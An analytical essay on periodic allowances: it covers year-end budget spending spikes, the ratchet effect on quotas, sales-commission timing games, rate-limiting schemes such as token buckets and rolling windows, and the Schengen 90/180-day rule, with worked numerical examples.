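Year-end surges don't appear everywhere. McCue, Prier and Lofaro (2021), in *Examining year-end spending spikes in the European Economic Area*, looked at large public contracts from 2009 to 2018. They found no consistent fourth-quarter spike across countries, although spikes were more likely in the most populous countries and in contracts for services and supplies. Large contracts usually take weeks or months to prepare, so they are probably the hardest purchases to rush through at year-end.

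### The case that late spending is not waste

Some late spending is early spending for the next year. A hospital that buys October's bandages in September uses up its budget but wastes little. In *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*, Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West found that spending at US Army hospitals rose at the end of the fiscal year and fell at the start of the next. Monthly spending was $5.6 million in November, between $6.1 million and $6.9 million for most of the year, and $7.7 million in September, according to Newswise's *Study of army hospitals shows increased but not unwise end of year*. Balakrishnan thought managers were making ordinary purchases early, not "burning through money on things like furniture or computers".

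The hospital data also support Liebman and Mahoney's claim that agencies save against uncertainty, though one can accept this and still doubt that agencies waste what they save. Spending fell more after the year-end than it had risen before it, which Balakrishnan and colleagues take as a sign that managers were building a reserve. The managers then spent more of this reserve as the year went on and they became less uncertain about their needs.

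Bringing purchases forward appears to be common in the Finnish data. December's share of spending was 4.5 percentage points above its share of the year, while January and February together were 2.8 points below theirs. About three-fifths of the December excess could therefore be spending that would otherwise have appeared in the next two months. Some of the excess reflects when officials recorded bills rather than early buying. In the seven municipalities for which Keloharju had billing dates, December's share was 12.8% by the date officials recorded the bill but 10.4% by the date on the bill itself.

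Agencies don't always use up their money. The Heritage Foundation's *Changing Current “Use It or Lose It” Policy* cites a GAO finding that the Department of Defense lost $127.61 billion in cancelled funds between fiscal 2009 and 2019. This doesn't show that officials were unconcerned about funds expiring, because some of the money may have been committed on time to contracts that later cost less than expected.

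Outside IT, *Use It or Lose It*, a study of US military reconstruction money, also links inefficient year-end spending to worse security outcomes during war. But harm found in one type of spending can't be assumed in others. IT had a larger last-week surge than federal contracts in general, and rushing a computer system can cause failures that ordering bandages early can't. Applying the IT result to all of the 8.7% of contract money spent in the last week would probably exaggerate the waste.

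### What would happen without expiry

The main explanations for late spending lead to different expectations about what agencies would do if they could keep unused money.

| Why agencies spend late | What they would do if money did not expire |
|---|---|
| They save in case they need the money later | Keep the reserve, so that the rush fades and quality improves |
| They put off the work of spending | Keep rushing, as long as their managers judge them by the fiscal year |
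| They plan badly | Rush less, but build up balances because their planning is no better |
| They buy next year's supplies early | Buy them when they need them, with little change in what they buy |

Liebman and Mahoney's explanation, that agencies save because of uncertainty, has some support from the US Department of Justice, which is allowed to keep some unused money for IT and has a much smaller year-end rush in IT spending. The main evidence against it comes from the UK, where departments could carry money forward but still spent heavily at the end of the year. In the 2015 version of *Putting it off for later*, Baumann reports that capital spending in the last month was 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK government and 3.06 times for Northern Ireland. According to Eichenauer's draft, Baumann also found larger spikes where spending was more predictable, although saving because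 of uncertainty should produce smaller spikes there.

Eichenauer favours the planning explanation. An agency needs qualified staff, suitable software and good reports on what it has already spent to end the year with a balance of exactly zero, and year-end spikes were smaller in countries with more effective bureaucracies. The 2016 draft found no conclusive evidence for either saving or procrastination. In the 2020 version, Eichenauer adds that unexpected demands for money reduce year-end spending. This fits the saving explanation, since an agency that has paid for an emergency has less of its reserve left. But it is only weak evidence against procrastination, because an emergency would also use up money that an agency had been slow to spend.

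If procrastination causes the year-end rush, the remedy has to make delay costly. *Putting it off for later* proposes a charge on departments' spending that varies over the year. In Baumann's model, the charge rises towards the end of the year and smooths spending out. The risk is that a department that sensibly saved for an emergency, and then had one in the last month, would pay the same charge as one that procrastinated.

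## When this period's use sets the next quota

Even when unspent money never expires, an official may use it up for fear that a leftover balance will shrink the next grant.

Economists first studied the problem in planned economies, where ministries set factories' output targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the practice of basing future targets partly on current performance "an almost universal feature of economic planning". The *ratchet effect* is the distortion that results when agents anticipate this and change their behaviour to influence the next target.

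### How much burning a future cut can justify

Suppose the quota-setter moves the quota part of the way towards the agent's latest use:

next quota = quota + λ × (use − quota),

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, an office that receives $1,000,000 and spends $900,000 will get $980,000 the next year. If it needs all its money from then on, it will spend the full $980,000 every year. There will be no further gap between use and quota, so the grant will never recover. By leaving $100,000 unspent once, the office has lost $20,000 a year for good.

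Let w be the value to the office of the last dollar it spends in a normal year, and r its discount rate. Each unspent dollar cuts the budget by λ dollars in every later year, so the office loses λw a year, which is worth λw/r today. With λ = 0.2, r = 10% and w = 1, the office loses future work worth two dollars today for each dollar it leaves unspent.

If the office can carry the dollar into next year, the dollar is worth w/(1 + r) to it today, or 91 cents. The office should therefore spend the dollar now on anything worth more than

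w/(1 + r) − λw/r.

Without a ratchet, the office would refuse anything worth less than 91 cents. With λ at 0.2, the threshold is below zero, so in a quiet year the office will spend its whole balance on things of no value, even if that takes some effort. A permanent cut of 9 cents for each unspent dollar is enough to bring the threshold to zero. This assumes that the quota-setter looks only at spending from the current grant, so the office can't reverse the cut by spending its savings later.

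The result depends on how long the official expects to stay. An official who will leave in two years, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, counts only two years of cuts. These are worth 35 cents per unspent dollar, so the official will refuse anything worth less than 56 cents. Moving officials more often would reduce this kind of burning, but would presumably make them care less about the office's work in other ways.

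Under a target, the same rule has the opposite effect. Suppose a factory earns a bonus b for every unit it makes above its target, and the planner adjusts the target by the formula above, with output in place of use. An extra unit this year earns b. But it raises next year's target by 0.2 units, the following year's by 0.16 and the one after that by 0.128, as the target drifts back towards the factory's usual output. The discounted cost of these higher targets is bλ/(r + λ), so the factory's real reward for the extra unit is only

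b × r/(r + λ).

With the same numbers as before, this is a third of the stated bonus. If the cost of making one more unit rises in proportion to output, the factory will make a third of what it would make under a fixed target. So an agent with a target produces too little to keep its target low, just as an agent with an allowance uses too much to keep its quota high.

### Why quota-setters revise quotas anyway

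A quota-setter could avoid this by ignoring past use, but would then lose useful information. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) therefore drop the fixed formula in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, an early version of their 1985 article. Their planner observes a firm's output, works out what it implies about the firm's ability, and then sets whatever terms look best for the next period.

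In a numerical example, a factory is either weak or strong, with equal probability, and only the factory knows which. Making y units costs a weak factory y²/2 and a strong one y²/4. The planner pays a bonus of 0.9 per unit and charges a fixed fee. At this bonus, a weak factory makes 0.9 units and a strong one makes 1.8. The planner wants even a weak factory to operate, so it can't charge more than 0.405. A fee of 0.405 takes all of a weak factory's profit and leaves a strong one with 0.405.

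If a strong factory makes 1.8 units in the first year, the planner learns that it is strong and raises the fee the next year until the profit is gone. If it makes 0.9 units instead, its first-year profit falls to about 0.20, but the planner learns nothing and offers the same terms again, so the factory earns 0.405 in the second year. Even if the factory values next year's profit at only 90% of this year's, hiding its strength is worth 0.57 over the two years, compared with 0.405 for working normally, so it makes half of what it could.

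The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-year bonus, because a strong factory that copies a weak one then gives up more. Freixas and colleagues find that the best first-year bonus is usually at least as high as the planner would choose for a single year. But in the example, the bonus would have to reach about 1.34 before a strong factory always revealed itself, which is too much if a unit is worth at most 1. In some cases the planner does better to set terms so harsh that a weak factory shuts down, since a strong factory is less tempted to imitate one that makes nothing.

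Freixas and colleagues expect the same thing in any long relationship where one side knows more than the other. They give the example of a fast typist who soon gets more work than everyone else. Tirole and Laffont (1988) extended the analysis and found that the ratchet effect leads agents of different ability to behave alike.

The model can be reversed for an allowance, so that an office with low needs imitates one with high needs by spending its full grant. When the money is about to expire, the office gives up almost nothing by doing this. Nearly every office will therefore spend everything, which makes full spending poor evidence of high need. An unspent balance is still good evidence of low need, because few offices would leave one if they expected a cut. A quota-setter who relies on unspent balances will take money mainly from the offices that were honest or careless enough to leave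 some.

The planner would do at least as well by committing in advance to how it will revise the terms. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely do. The planner can break its commitment, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Long-term plans for many firms are expensive to design, and the planner may later learn information it would want to use.

The simple formula with λ also somewhat understates planners' foresight. Roland (1990) objects that models of Soviet-type economies usually have the planner adjust its expectations in a crude, mechanical way, and argues for a planner with rational expectations. Such a planner would know that factories hide capacity and could set targets above recent output to allow for it. A factory that really was weak would then face a target it could not meet.

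### Whether cuts and higher targets actually follow

There is little direct evidence on what happens to budgets after money goes unspent, though people often cite the fear of cuts. Lee and Plummer's *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* (2007), one of the few tests, found that Texas school districts' budgets rose more after overspending than they fell after underspending of the same size. If that holds elsewhere, λ is smaller for unspent money than for overspending, and officials may be exaggerating the danger of leaving money unspent.

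A clear link between underspending and cuts wouldn't prove that anyone was punishing thrift, because a district with fewer pupils will spend less this year and need less next year. But the official's incentive to spend this year depends on the cut they expect, and it is the same whether that cut is a punishment or a sensible forecast.

The evidence on targets is better, but mixed. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They observed substantial ratchet effects, which nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market. This makes sense because a worker who has shown ability can move to another employer. Competition is unlikely to reduce ratchet effects in annual appropriations, since a government agency has only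 one Congress to ask for its budget.

*The Ratchet Effect* (2024) used nine annual surveys of senior managers, from 2011 to 2019. Managers who did well one year found their next target easier, whereas harmful ratcheting should have made it harder. The pattern was stronger where good managers had more private information and where the firm could make more credible long-term commitments. This suggests that many firms let successful managers keep some of the benefit, much as Freixas and colleagues' planner would if it could commit. However, the surveys measured how hard managers thought their targets were, and a manager who has just had a good year may be too confident about the next one.

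A supervisor can also weaken the ratchet by basing each employee's target on other people's results, as IESE, a Spanish business school, recommends. An employee's extra output then does little to raise their own target. The method requires peers who do similar work, and it fails if they all agree to work slowly.

### Moving work across the boundary

A periodic target also distorts the timing of work, even if the target never changes. Soviet factories are a clear historical example. The American economist Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Many factories worked slowly at the start of the month, then rushed to meet the plan with overtime at the end. Russians called this *shturmovshchina*, or "storming". Managers also tried to keep a "safety factor" of hidden capacity so that they could meet the plan if something went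 wrong.

The bonus scheme explains part of this. In the older Soviet scheme, as Freixas and colleagues represent it, a firm lost more for each unit below the target than it gained for each unit above it. Managers therefore had a strong reason to reach the target by the last day but little reason to exceed it, especially if doing so could raise the next target. But factories also stormed because their supplies arrived late, often from other factories that were storming, so better incentives at one factory would not have fixed the delays.

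Market economies have a milder version of this pattern. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. This effect is separate from ordinary calendar patterns such as Christmas sales. Oyer attributes it to contracts in which salespeople's and executives' pay doesn't rise evenly with revenue, which gives them a reason to vary their effort, change prices or influence when customers buy.

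If salespeople work harder before a deadline, the firm may gain sales, but if they talk a customer into buying in December instead of January, it gains very little. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality* (Oyer, 1995), an earlier version of the research, reports that average prices fell substantially towards the end of the fiscal year in many industries, but that price cuts could not explain the whole pattern in sales. Oyer thinks all salespeople can vary their effort, while only some can influence when customers buy.

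People who sell enterprise software, meaning large and expensive systems for companies, have a lot of influence over when a deal closes, because it may take years to negotiate. Their commission rates also rise steeply with their sales in the quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), a blog post, gives a typical scale: 2% for sales of $100,000, 5% for $500,000, 8% for $1 million, and up to 25% for $8 million.

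Suppose these rates apply to everything sold in the quarter, and a salesperson has two deals of $600,000 each. If the deals close in separate quarters, the salesperson earns 5% on each, for a total of $60,000. If both close in the same quarter, the salesperson earns 8%, or $96,000. The salesperson could offer the second customer 10% off to sign early and still earn $91,200. The firm would lose $60,000 on the price and pay $31,200 more in commission, for a sale it was going to make anyway.

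Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured this at a leading software vendor. Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, reports that the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less commission the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount associated with that incentive. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal earned them the most commission. The resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue.

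A reader of Kwak's blog with 25 years in the industry doubted that commissions were the main cause. The reader said that executives press for deals at the end of every quarter, managers have to approve large discounts, and customers have learned to wait for them. This is plausible, but pressure from executives should lower prices for everyone in the last week of a quarter, whereas Larkin's estimate relies on differences in what each salesperson stood to gain. Larkin also checked that the vendor wasn't simply charging different customers different prices.

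The form of the reward also affects how salespeople respond to targets. *Bonuses versus commissions*, a field study of a single firm, found that a lump-sum bonus plan produced lower short-term revenue and more timing games than a commission plan, but that salespeople on commission neglected more of the work that didn't directly earn them money. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) ran a randomised trial at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. A prepaid bonus creates some of the pressure of an expiring allowance, because the dealer could lose money it already has. The trial found strong signs of harm, although the estimates were imprecise, and the researchers show that gaming can explain the harm.

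### Whether a firm can gain by tolerating the games

Larkin's figure is a gross cost, so it leaves out any sales the firm won because its commission plan made people work harder. Kwak notes that this extra effort may more than pay for the discounts, and reports Larkin's suggestion that such plans attract overconfident salespeople, who work hard for top rates they will probably never reach. Kwak's own guess is that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay, and some would leave. Steenburgh (2008) finds that bonuses mainly lead salespeople to work harder rather than to shift the timing of orders, which supports the view that such plans increase effort.

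Au and Kawai (2015) argue in *Optimality of Quota Contract* that a firm can benefit from the gaming itself, whereas in all of the earlier arguments it is an unfortunate side effect.

They argue that a firm can pay smaller bonuses now if salespeople believe that a bad first period will cost them the chance to earn bonuses in the second. But after a bad first period, the firm would rather offer a new bonus and get some work done than carry out this threat. Salespeople know this, so the threat doesn't motivate them.

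Suppose a salesperson has two chances to make a sale in the first period and one in the second, and can secretly hold back a finished sale. The firm pays a first-period bonus only for reporting two sales. A salesperson who misses that target must report two sales in the second period to earn anything. Someone who makes one sale in the first period will therefore hold it back and try for another in the second. Someone who makes none gives up, because one remaining chance isn't enough to reach the second target.

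The firm can't tell these two people apart because both reported nothing. If it offers an easier bonus to get the second one working again, the first can collect it by reporting the hidden sale, without doing any more work. When each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, eight out of nine people who report nothing are hiding a sale, so the easier bonus would be mostly wasted. The firm therefore keeps the harsh terms, which makes its threat credible.

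Au and Kawai's reasoning is sound, but their result requires demanding conditions. The firm can't see finished sales, salespeople are nearly as patient as the firm, and effort is fairly burdensome in the second period. The firm must also make the next target harder after a failure, which is the reverse of the ratchet effect, so a firm that starts every quarter from zero doesn't get this benefit. Au and Kawai cite mortgage lenders that do raise the target, by adding a loan officer's monthly shortfall to the following month's target.

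The size of the gain also matters. Suppose effort raises the chance of each sale from 40% to 80%, and costs the salesperson 6% of a sale's value in the first period and 10% in the second. The firm discounts second-period income by 5% and the salesperson by 6%. In Au and Kawai's model, the firm then earns about 3% more profit with the target than with a flat commission on every sale. Gaming does direct harm in the model only by delaying some sales. Salespeople never cut prices to close a deal, and they can't bring a sale forward from the next period, a possibility Au and Kawai leave to later work. In this example, price cuts costing 3% of revenue would wipe out the gain, and the software vendor was losing at least twice that.

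## Fixed windows, rolling windows, token buckets and random resets

Salespeople gain by moving two deals into the same quarter. An agent with an allowance can also gain around a reset, by using up one period's units just before it and the next period's just after. When an agency does this with an annual budget, the harm is mostly poor purchases. A web server, however, can fail when too many requests arrive at once, so engineers care about exactly how many requests a limit allows in a short time.

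### The largest burst under each rule

Suppose a server allows each client 100 requests an hour. With a fixed window that starts on the hour, a client can send 100 requests at 11:59 and another 100 at 12:00, or 200 in two minutes, without breaking the rule. The client can't send more than 200 in any stretch of up to an hour, since such a stretch touches at most two windows. A stretch of W hours touches at most ⌈W⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈W⌉ is W rounded up to a whole number, so the client can send at most 100(⌈W⌉ + 1) requests in that time.

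A rolling window allows at most 100 requests in any hour, and so at most 100⌈W⌉ in any W hours. A client can still send all 100 in the same second.

A *token bucket* is a stock of units that refills at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum b. Each request removes one unit, and a client that finds the bucket empty has to wait. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text that language models process.) At the start of a stretch of length W, the bucket holds at most b units, and at most rW more arrive before the end. The client can't use units that aren't there, so it can send at most

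b + rW.

With a stock of b = 100 and a refill of r = 100 an hour, a token bucket can allow 200 requests in an hour, which is no better than the fixed window, although the second hundred can only go through gradually. To guarantee no more than 100 in any hour, the operator has to make b and r add up to 100, for example with a stock of 20 and a refill of 80 an hour. A client with steady work then gets only 80 requests an hour.

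| Rule | Most in 5 minutes | Most in an hour | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 an hour | 200 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Rolling window, 100 an hour | 100 | 100 | 2,400 |
| Token bucket, stock 100, refill 100 an hour | 108 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Token bucket, stock 20, refill 80 an hour | 26 | 100 | 1,940 |

An operator can also combine limits. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* adds a peak rate p to the bucket, so that traffic over a time T is at most the smaller of b + rT and M + pT, where M is the largest packet size. If the server in the example also limited clients to a peak of 10 requests a minute, the larger bucket would let through at most 51 requests in five minutes instead of 108.

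A limit on bursts lets an operator promise a maximum delay, which a limit on the average rate can't do. If a server handles only one client and clears requests faster than that client's bucket refills, its queue can never be longer than the bucket's capacity. With a capacity of 100 and a server that clears 10 requests a second, no request waits more than 10 seconds. *RFC 2212* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standards document, applies this idea to whole networks, where queueing delay depends largely on the size of the bucket.

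### How a request counter works

For a fixed window, the server stores the current window's number and a request count for each client. When a request arrives, the server works out which window it falls in and resets the count to zero if that window is new. If the count is below 100, the server allows the request and adds one to the count. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

To enforce an exact rolling window, the server must log the time of every request it allowed in the past hour. When a new request arrives, the server deletes the entries that are more than an hour old, counts the rest, and allows the request if there are fewer than 100. The log can hold up to 100 timestamps per client. With a million clients and a limit of 10,000 each, the server could have to store ten billion.

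Many servers avoid this by estimating the rolling count from two fixed windows. They take the count so far in the current hour and add the previous hour's count multiplied by the fraction of that hour still within the last 60 minutes. At 12:15, three-quarters of the hour from 11:00 to 12:00 still counts. If the client sent 80 requests in that hour and 30 since noon, the estimate is 30 + 0.75 × 80 = 90, so a server with a limit of 100 allows ten more.

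The estimate assumes that the earlier requests were evenly spread. If all 80 came at 11:50, the true count at 12:15 is 110, and the client is over the limit. In the worst case, a client sends 100 requests just before noon and about 100 more over the following hour as the estimate falls. The method therefore allows almost 200 requests in an hour, as a fixed window does, but at most 108 in any five minutes. It can also be too strict. If a client sent 100 requests at 11:01 and no more after that, the true count at 12:15 is zero, but the estimate is 75.

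A server needs to store only two numbers for a token bucket, the stock and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, the server adds the refill for the time since then, caps the total at b, and removes one token if one is available. Requests can also use different numbers of tokens. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes a version in which a packet of size S uses S tokens.

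Operators also have to decide how full a bucket starts and what happens when it is empty. Linux's token bucket filter starts with a full bucket, according to Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, so restarting it amounts to a reset. When the bucket is empty, the filter queues packets, up to a limit, instead of refusing them. According to the textbook chapter, packets that comply with a bucket at one router can still break the same limit at a later one if they have piled up on the way.

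### Two stays joined into one

The boundary of a fixed window can also matter outside computing, as in the Schengen area, a group of European countries without routine border checks between them. The original rule gave visitors who didn't need a visa a quota of three months' stay during the six months after their "first entry", so the window started when the visitor arrived.

Nicolae Bot, a Romanian citizen, stayed in the Schengen area from 15 August to 2 November 2002 and again from late November to late January. He came back through Hungary on 23 February 2003. French police stopped him on 25 March, and the local prefect ordered his removal the next day. Bot had spent more than three months in the area during the six months from August, but that period had ended in mid-February and he had been back for only a few weeks. France's highest administrative court asked the European Court of Justice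 whether his return counted as a new first entry.

In *Nicolae Bot contre Préfet du Val-de-Marne* (2006), the European Court of Justice held that a visitor's first entry opened a six-month period, and that the first arrival after that period ended opened another, with a new three-month allowance. The ruling didn't clear Bot completely, because countries could still penalise a visitor for overstaying in an earlier period.

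The European Commission and Finland had warned the court that this reading would allow a visit of almost six months with a night or so abroad. A visitor could enter for a single day to start the clock and leave the same day. The visitor could then return for the last three months, less a day, of the six-month period, leave for one day, and come back for another three months. This is the same burst as the 200 requests around noon, except that the visitor makes a short trip early on to put the boundary where it will be most useful. Any window that opens at first use can be exploited this way, including Anthropic's five-hour one.

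The Commission and Finland wanted to count back from the latest entry. The European Court of Justice agreed that this would stop visitors from staying more than three months in any six, but said that the text didn't provide for it. It also thought the alternative readings were so complex that countries might apply them differently and visitors might not know how long they could stay. It said lawmakers could change the law if they wanted to prevent back-to-back stays.

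They did so seven years later, when *Regulation (EU) No 610/2013* replaced "three months during the six months following the date of first entry" with "90 days in any 180-day period", with effect from 18 October 2013. The current border code, *Regulation (EU) 2016/399*, keeps that limit and states that officials must consider the 180 days before each day of the stay. The days of arrival and departure both count.

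Under the new count, Bot's first two stays alone would have put him over the limit, because the 180 days up to 25 March 2003 included 37 days of the first and about two months of the second.

Because a rolling window counts days already spent, the change affected people who were already travelling. In one worked example from the Swiss Federal Department of Justice and Police, a visitor had spent 90 days in the area between February and June 2013 and wanted to spend another 90 there from August to October. The old rule allowed this. Under the new rule, the visitor had to leave by 17 October, because a border guard who checked the passport the next day would count well over 90 days.

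### The four-day example without a last day

Moving from a fixed window to a rolling one also changes how selective an agent is. In the four-day example, with one unit per period and a daily opportunity worth between 0 and 1, the agent's reservation value fell to zero by the last day. If the rule instead allows at most one use in any four consecutive days, the agent must wait three days after each use before it can act again on the fourth. A token bucket that holds one unit and refills by a quarter of a unit a day has the same effect.

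Let g be the average value the agent earns per day in the long run, and c the lowest value it accepts. If it acts today, it gives up three days on which it could otherwise have acted. A day is worth g on average, so the agent should act only if the opportunity is worth more than three of them:

c = 3g.

To find g, count 3g of the value of each use as payment for the three blocked days, at g each. All days together average g, so what remains must also average g over the days on which the agent is free to act. On such a day, the opportunity is worth more than c with probability 1 − c, and then exceeds it by (1 − c)/2 on average. Therefore

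g = (1 − c)² / 2.

Combining the two equations gives 3c² − 8c + 3 = 0, so c = 0.45 and g = 0.150.

Suppose the rolling window is replaced by a reset that arrives each night with probability 1/4, regardless of when the last one came. After a use, the agent waits four nights on average for a new unit. If it had kept the old unit, it could have acted the next day, so it again loses three days on average. The number of lost days varies, but the agent's long-run earnings depend only on the average, so both equations and both answers stay the same.

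| | Fixed window | Rolling window | Random reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value accepted | 0.70, falling to 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value earned per day | 0.185 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Average days per use | 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Average value of a use | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chance of another use the next day | 7% | 0 | 14% |

The agent's standard no longer drops sharply, because there is no last day. Under the rolling window, a unit that the agent doesn't use today will still be there tomorrow, with the same chance of being put to good use. Under random resets, an unused unit can expire, but the chance is the same every night, so an agent that has held its unit for ten days is in the same position as one that received it this morning. An opportunity worth 0.6 is now good enough whenever the agent has a unit, whereas under the fixed window that depended on the date.

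Total use falls by 17% under both rolling windows and random resets. With a standard of 0.45, the agent takes 1.8 days on average to find something acceptable, on top of the three days it loses. Under a rolling window, each day of waiting delays every later use, while a fixed reset comes on the same date whatever the agent does. Under random resets, about one reset in six adds nothing because the agent still has its unit.

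The average use is slightly worse than under the fixed window, even though the agent no longer burns units on day 4. Waiting now means fewer future uses, so the agent is less selective than it was on days 1 and 2. If each use costs the quota-setter 0.4, every use is now worth at least its cost, whereas about 9% were worth less under the fixed window. Yet value minus cost falls from 0.085 to 0.068 a day. The quota-setter would now prefer a constant standard of 0.62, and its disagreement with the agent is spread over every day instead of coming almost entirely on the last.

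Part of that loss comes from the agent using its allowance less often. If the chance of a reset rises from 25% to 30% a night, the agent again averages one use every four days and earns 0.176 a day, 5% less than under the fixed window. That 5% is a fair measure of what the agent loses by not knowing the reset date.

A rolling window is worth using where uses do more harm when they come close together, as with server requests, long working hours or doses of radiation. In this example, 37% of uses under the fixed window come less than four days after the one before, and the rolling window prevents all of these. Preventing waste is not enough to justify the rolling window here.

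Random resets are worse than either rule in this respect. A client that gets 100 requests at each reset, with one reset an hour on average, will sometimes get two or three resets within minutes, and there is no fixed limit on how many requests it can make in that time. Resets can also be far apart. In the four-day example, about 6% of waits for a new unit last more than ten nights, which would be intolerable for an office that has to pay salaries.

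Random resets also prevent the agent from knowing which day is the last only if it can't predict them. Suppose the quota-setter draws the length of each period at random from one to seven days. The average is still four, but an agent that reaches the seventh day knows that its unit will expire that night, and will use it on anything. Announcing a reset in advance has the same effect, and so would a habit of resetting on Fridays. OpenAI's unannounced resets come on top of a weekly one with a known date, so they can't remove the deadline by themselves.

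### Bursts that come back, and plans that are hard to make

A rolling window returns each unit a fixed time after the agent used it. With a one-hour window, a client that sends 100 requests at noon gets all 100 back at one o'clock. If it has work waiting, it will send another 100 then, and again at two, so even an accidental burst repeats every hour until the backlog is gone. A token bucket that holds 100 units allows the first burst and then releases one unit every 36 seconds, so a busy client settles into a steady rate.

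This also makes a rolling allowance hard to plan around. The European Commission's *User Manual for the Short-Stay "Schengen" Calculator* (2020) gives the example of a visitor who spent 10 days in the Schengen area in January 2015, 30 days in March, and 40 days from 1 May to 9 June. The visitor can stay for at most 20 days if they return on 7 August, but 50 days if they wait until 8 August.

The January days have dropped out of the count by then, so the visitor has used 70 days and has 20 left. If the stay starts on 7 August, those 20 days run out on 26 August, but the March days only begin to drop out on 28 August, so the visitor has no day left for 27 August. If it starts on 8 August, the 20 days last until 27 August, and for the next 30 days an old day leaves the count for each new one that enters it. Few travellers would notice this without the calculator. The simplest safe plan is to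 stay for 90 days and then leave for 90, a pattern that can be repeated every 180 days, since the European Commission confirms that 90 days' unbroken absence always restores the full allowance.

Under a fixed window, an agent needs to know only how much it has left and when the next reset is. Under a rolling window, it needs to know the date of every recent use, which also makes the problem harder for a learning program. A token bucket is easier still, because the current number of tokens is all the agent needs to know about its past use.

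The quota-setter's records of the same history also have to be correct. Euronews' *The easy way to keep track of days spent in the Schengen Area* (2026) explains that visitors can look up their remaining days online under Europe's new Entry/Exit System, which has replaced passport stamps. But the system has missed some departures. In October 2026 a border officer in Marseille told the novelist Jojo Moyes that she had overstayed, because the system had failed to record her leaving Portugal in May. According to the Frommer's article *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You*, she had spent 23 days in Europe over six months, and the officer warned her that she faced a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before correcting the record. Dozens of travellers have reported similar problems to the consumer group Which?.

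A missing departure would also cause trouble under a first-entry rule, because the visitor would seem never to have left. The court's worry about complexity was still reasonable, since the Commission's calculator gives no answer if even one entry or exit date is missing.

### When everyone resets together

Limiting each client's requests doesn't stop many clients from sending theirs at the same time. Suppose a thousand clients each have 100 requests an hour, and all their windows start on the hour. If they all have work waiting, 100,000 requests can arrive in the first minute, although the average over the hour is only about 1,700 a minute. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard for telling clients about their limits, warns that if a daily quota resets at 18:00 and the server tells every client how long to wait, they will probably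 all return at 18:00.

Their remedy is to add jitter, a small random amount, to the waiting time that the server reports. Spread over ten minutes, the 100,000 requests would arrive at 10,000 a minute. This works only for clients that wait as long as the server tells them to, and a client that knows the real reset time can ignore the reported wait.

Staggering the resets themselves is more reliable. If the thousand windows start at evenly spaced times, about 17 clients reset each minute. Even if each one uses its whole allowance at once, the server gets about 1,700 requests a minute, which is just the average rate. Anthropic's separate weekly reset times should spread load this way. Chinese drivers' separate cycles should too, at least for the schools that run the courses.

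The standard also covers a client that rushes near the end of its window. Suppose the limit is 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, and a client has used none of them with 10 seconds left. A simple program might divide the remaining quota by the remaining time and calculate that it may send 1,000 requests a second, a hundred times the intended average. The resulting burst would resemble officials' September spending rush, but without the fear of losing unspent money. Polli and colleagues advise the server to report a smaller remaining quota or a longer wait if it couldn't handle such a load, and to pair any long window with a short one.

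In one example of paired limits, a client can use 5,000 units a day and 1,000 an hour. After using 4,900 in the first 14 hours, it has 100 left for the next ten, so the hourly limit no longer matters. The hourly limit caps how fast the client can use units, but the client still has an incentive to use up what is left before the daily reset.

Staggering reset dates doesn't remove that incentive either. If US agencies had different fiscal years, each would still rush to spend at the end of its own, but suppliers would be less busy at any one time. That could save money where crowding raises prices, as it does in Ukraine every December. Staggering could also give agencies a new way to avoid expiry if they can pass money to one another, as East Coast officials tried to do using the three-hour time difference with the West Coast.

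## Carryover, caps and borrowing

With staggered resets, each agent still has its own deadline. The obvious way to remove that deadline is to let the agent carry over its unused allowance.

Suppose the quota-setter in the four-day example makes a one-off exception and lets the agent keep an unused unit for one more period. An agent that saves its unit then starts the next period with two units, worth 1.320 in total, instead of one, worth 0.742. The saved unit adds 0.58, so the agent's standard on day 4 rises from 0 to 0.58.

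If the exception becomes a standing rule, the last-day standard rises to 0.68, because an agent with an old unit can use that one first and save the new one. In a period that begins with one unit, the agent's standard falls from 0.79 on day 1 to 0.68 on day 4. It earns 0.204 a day, compared with 0.185 when units expire. The agent still burns some units, because if it has two left on day 4 it will use the older one on anything. But it uses a unit on something worth less than 0.4 in under 3% of periods, down from about 9%.

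With unlimited carryover, a patient agent does best by keeping its standard close to 0.75 every day. A quarter of opportunities are worth more than that, so the agent uses one unit every four days on average, which matches its allowance. These uses are worth 0.875 on average, so the agent earns 0.219 a day, more than under fixed windows, rolling windows or random resets.

The drawback for the quota-setter is that unused units accumulate. Use matches supply only on average, and nothing brings the stock back down after a run of poor opportunities. An agent that always applies a standard of 0.75 will have, on average, about six units left over after 100 periods and about thirteen after 400. On a server, a client allowed 100 requests an hour could stay idle for ten hours and then send 1,100 at once. Server operators can't accept such bursts, so a token bucket has a maximum.

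### Caps, decay and borrowing

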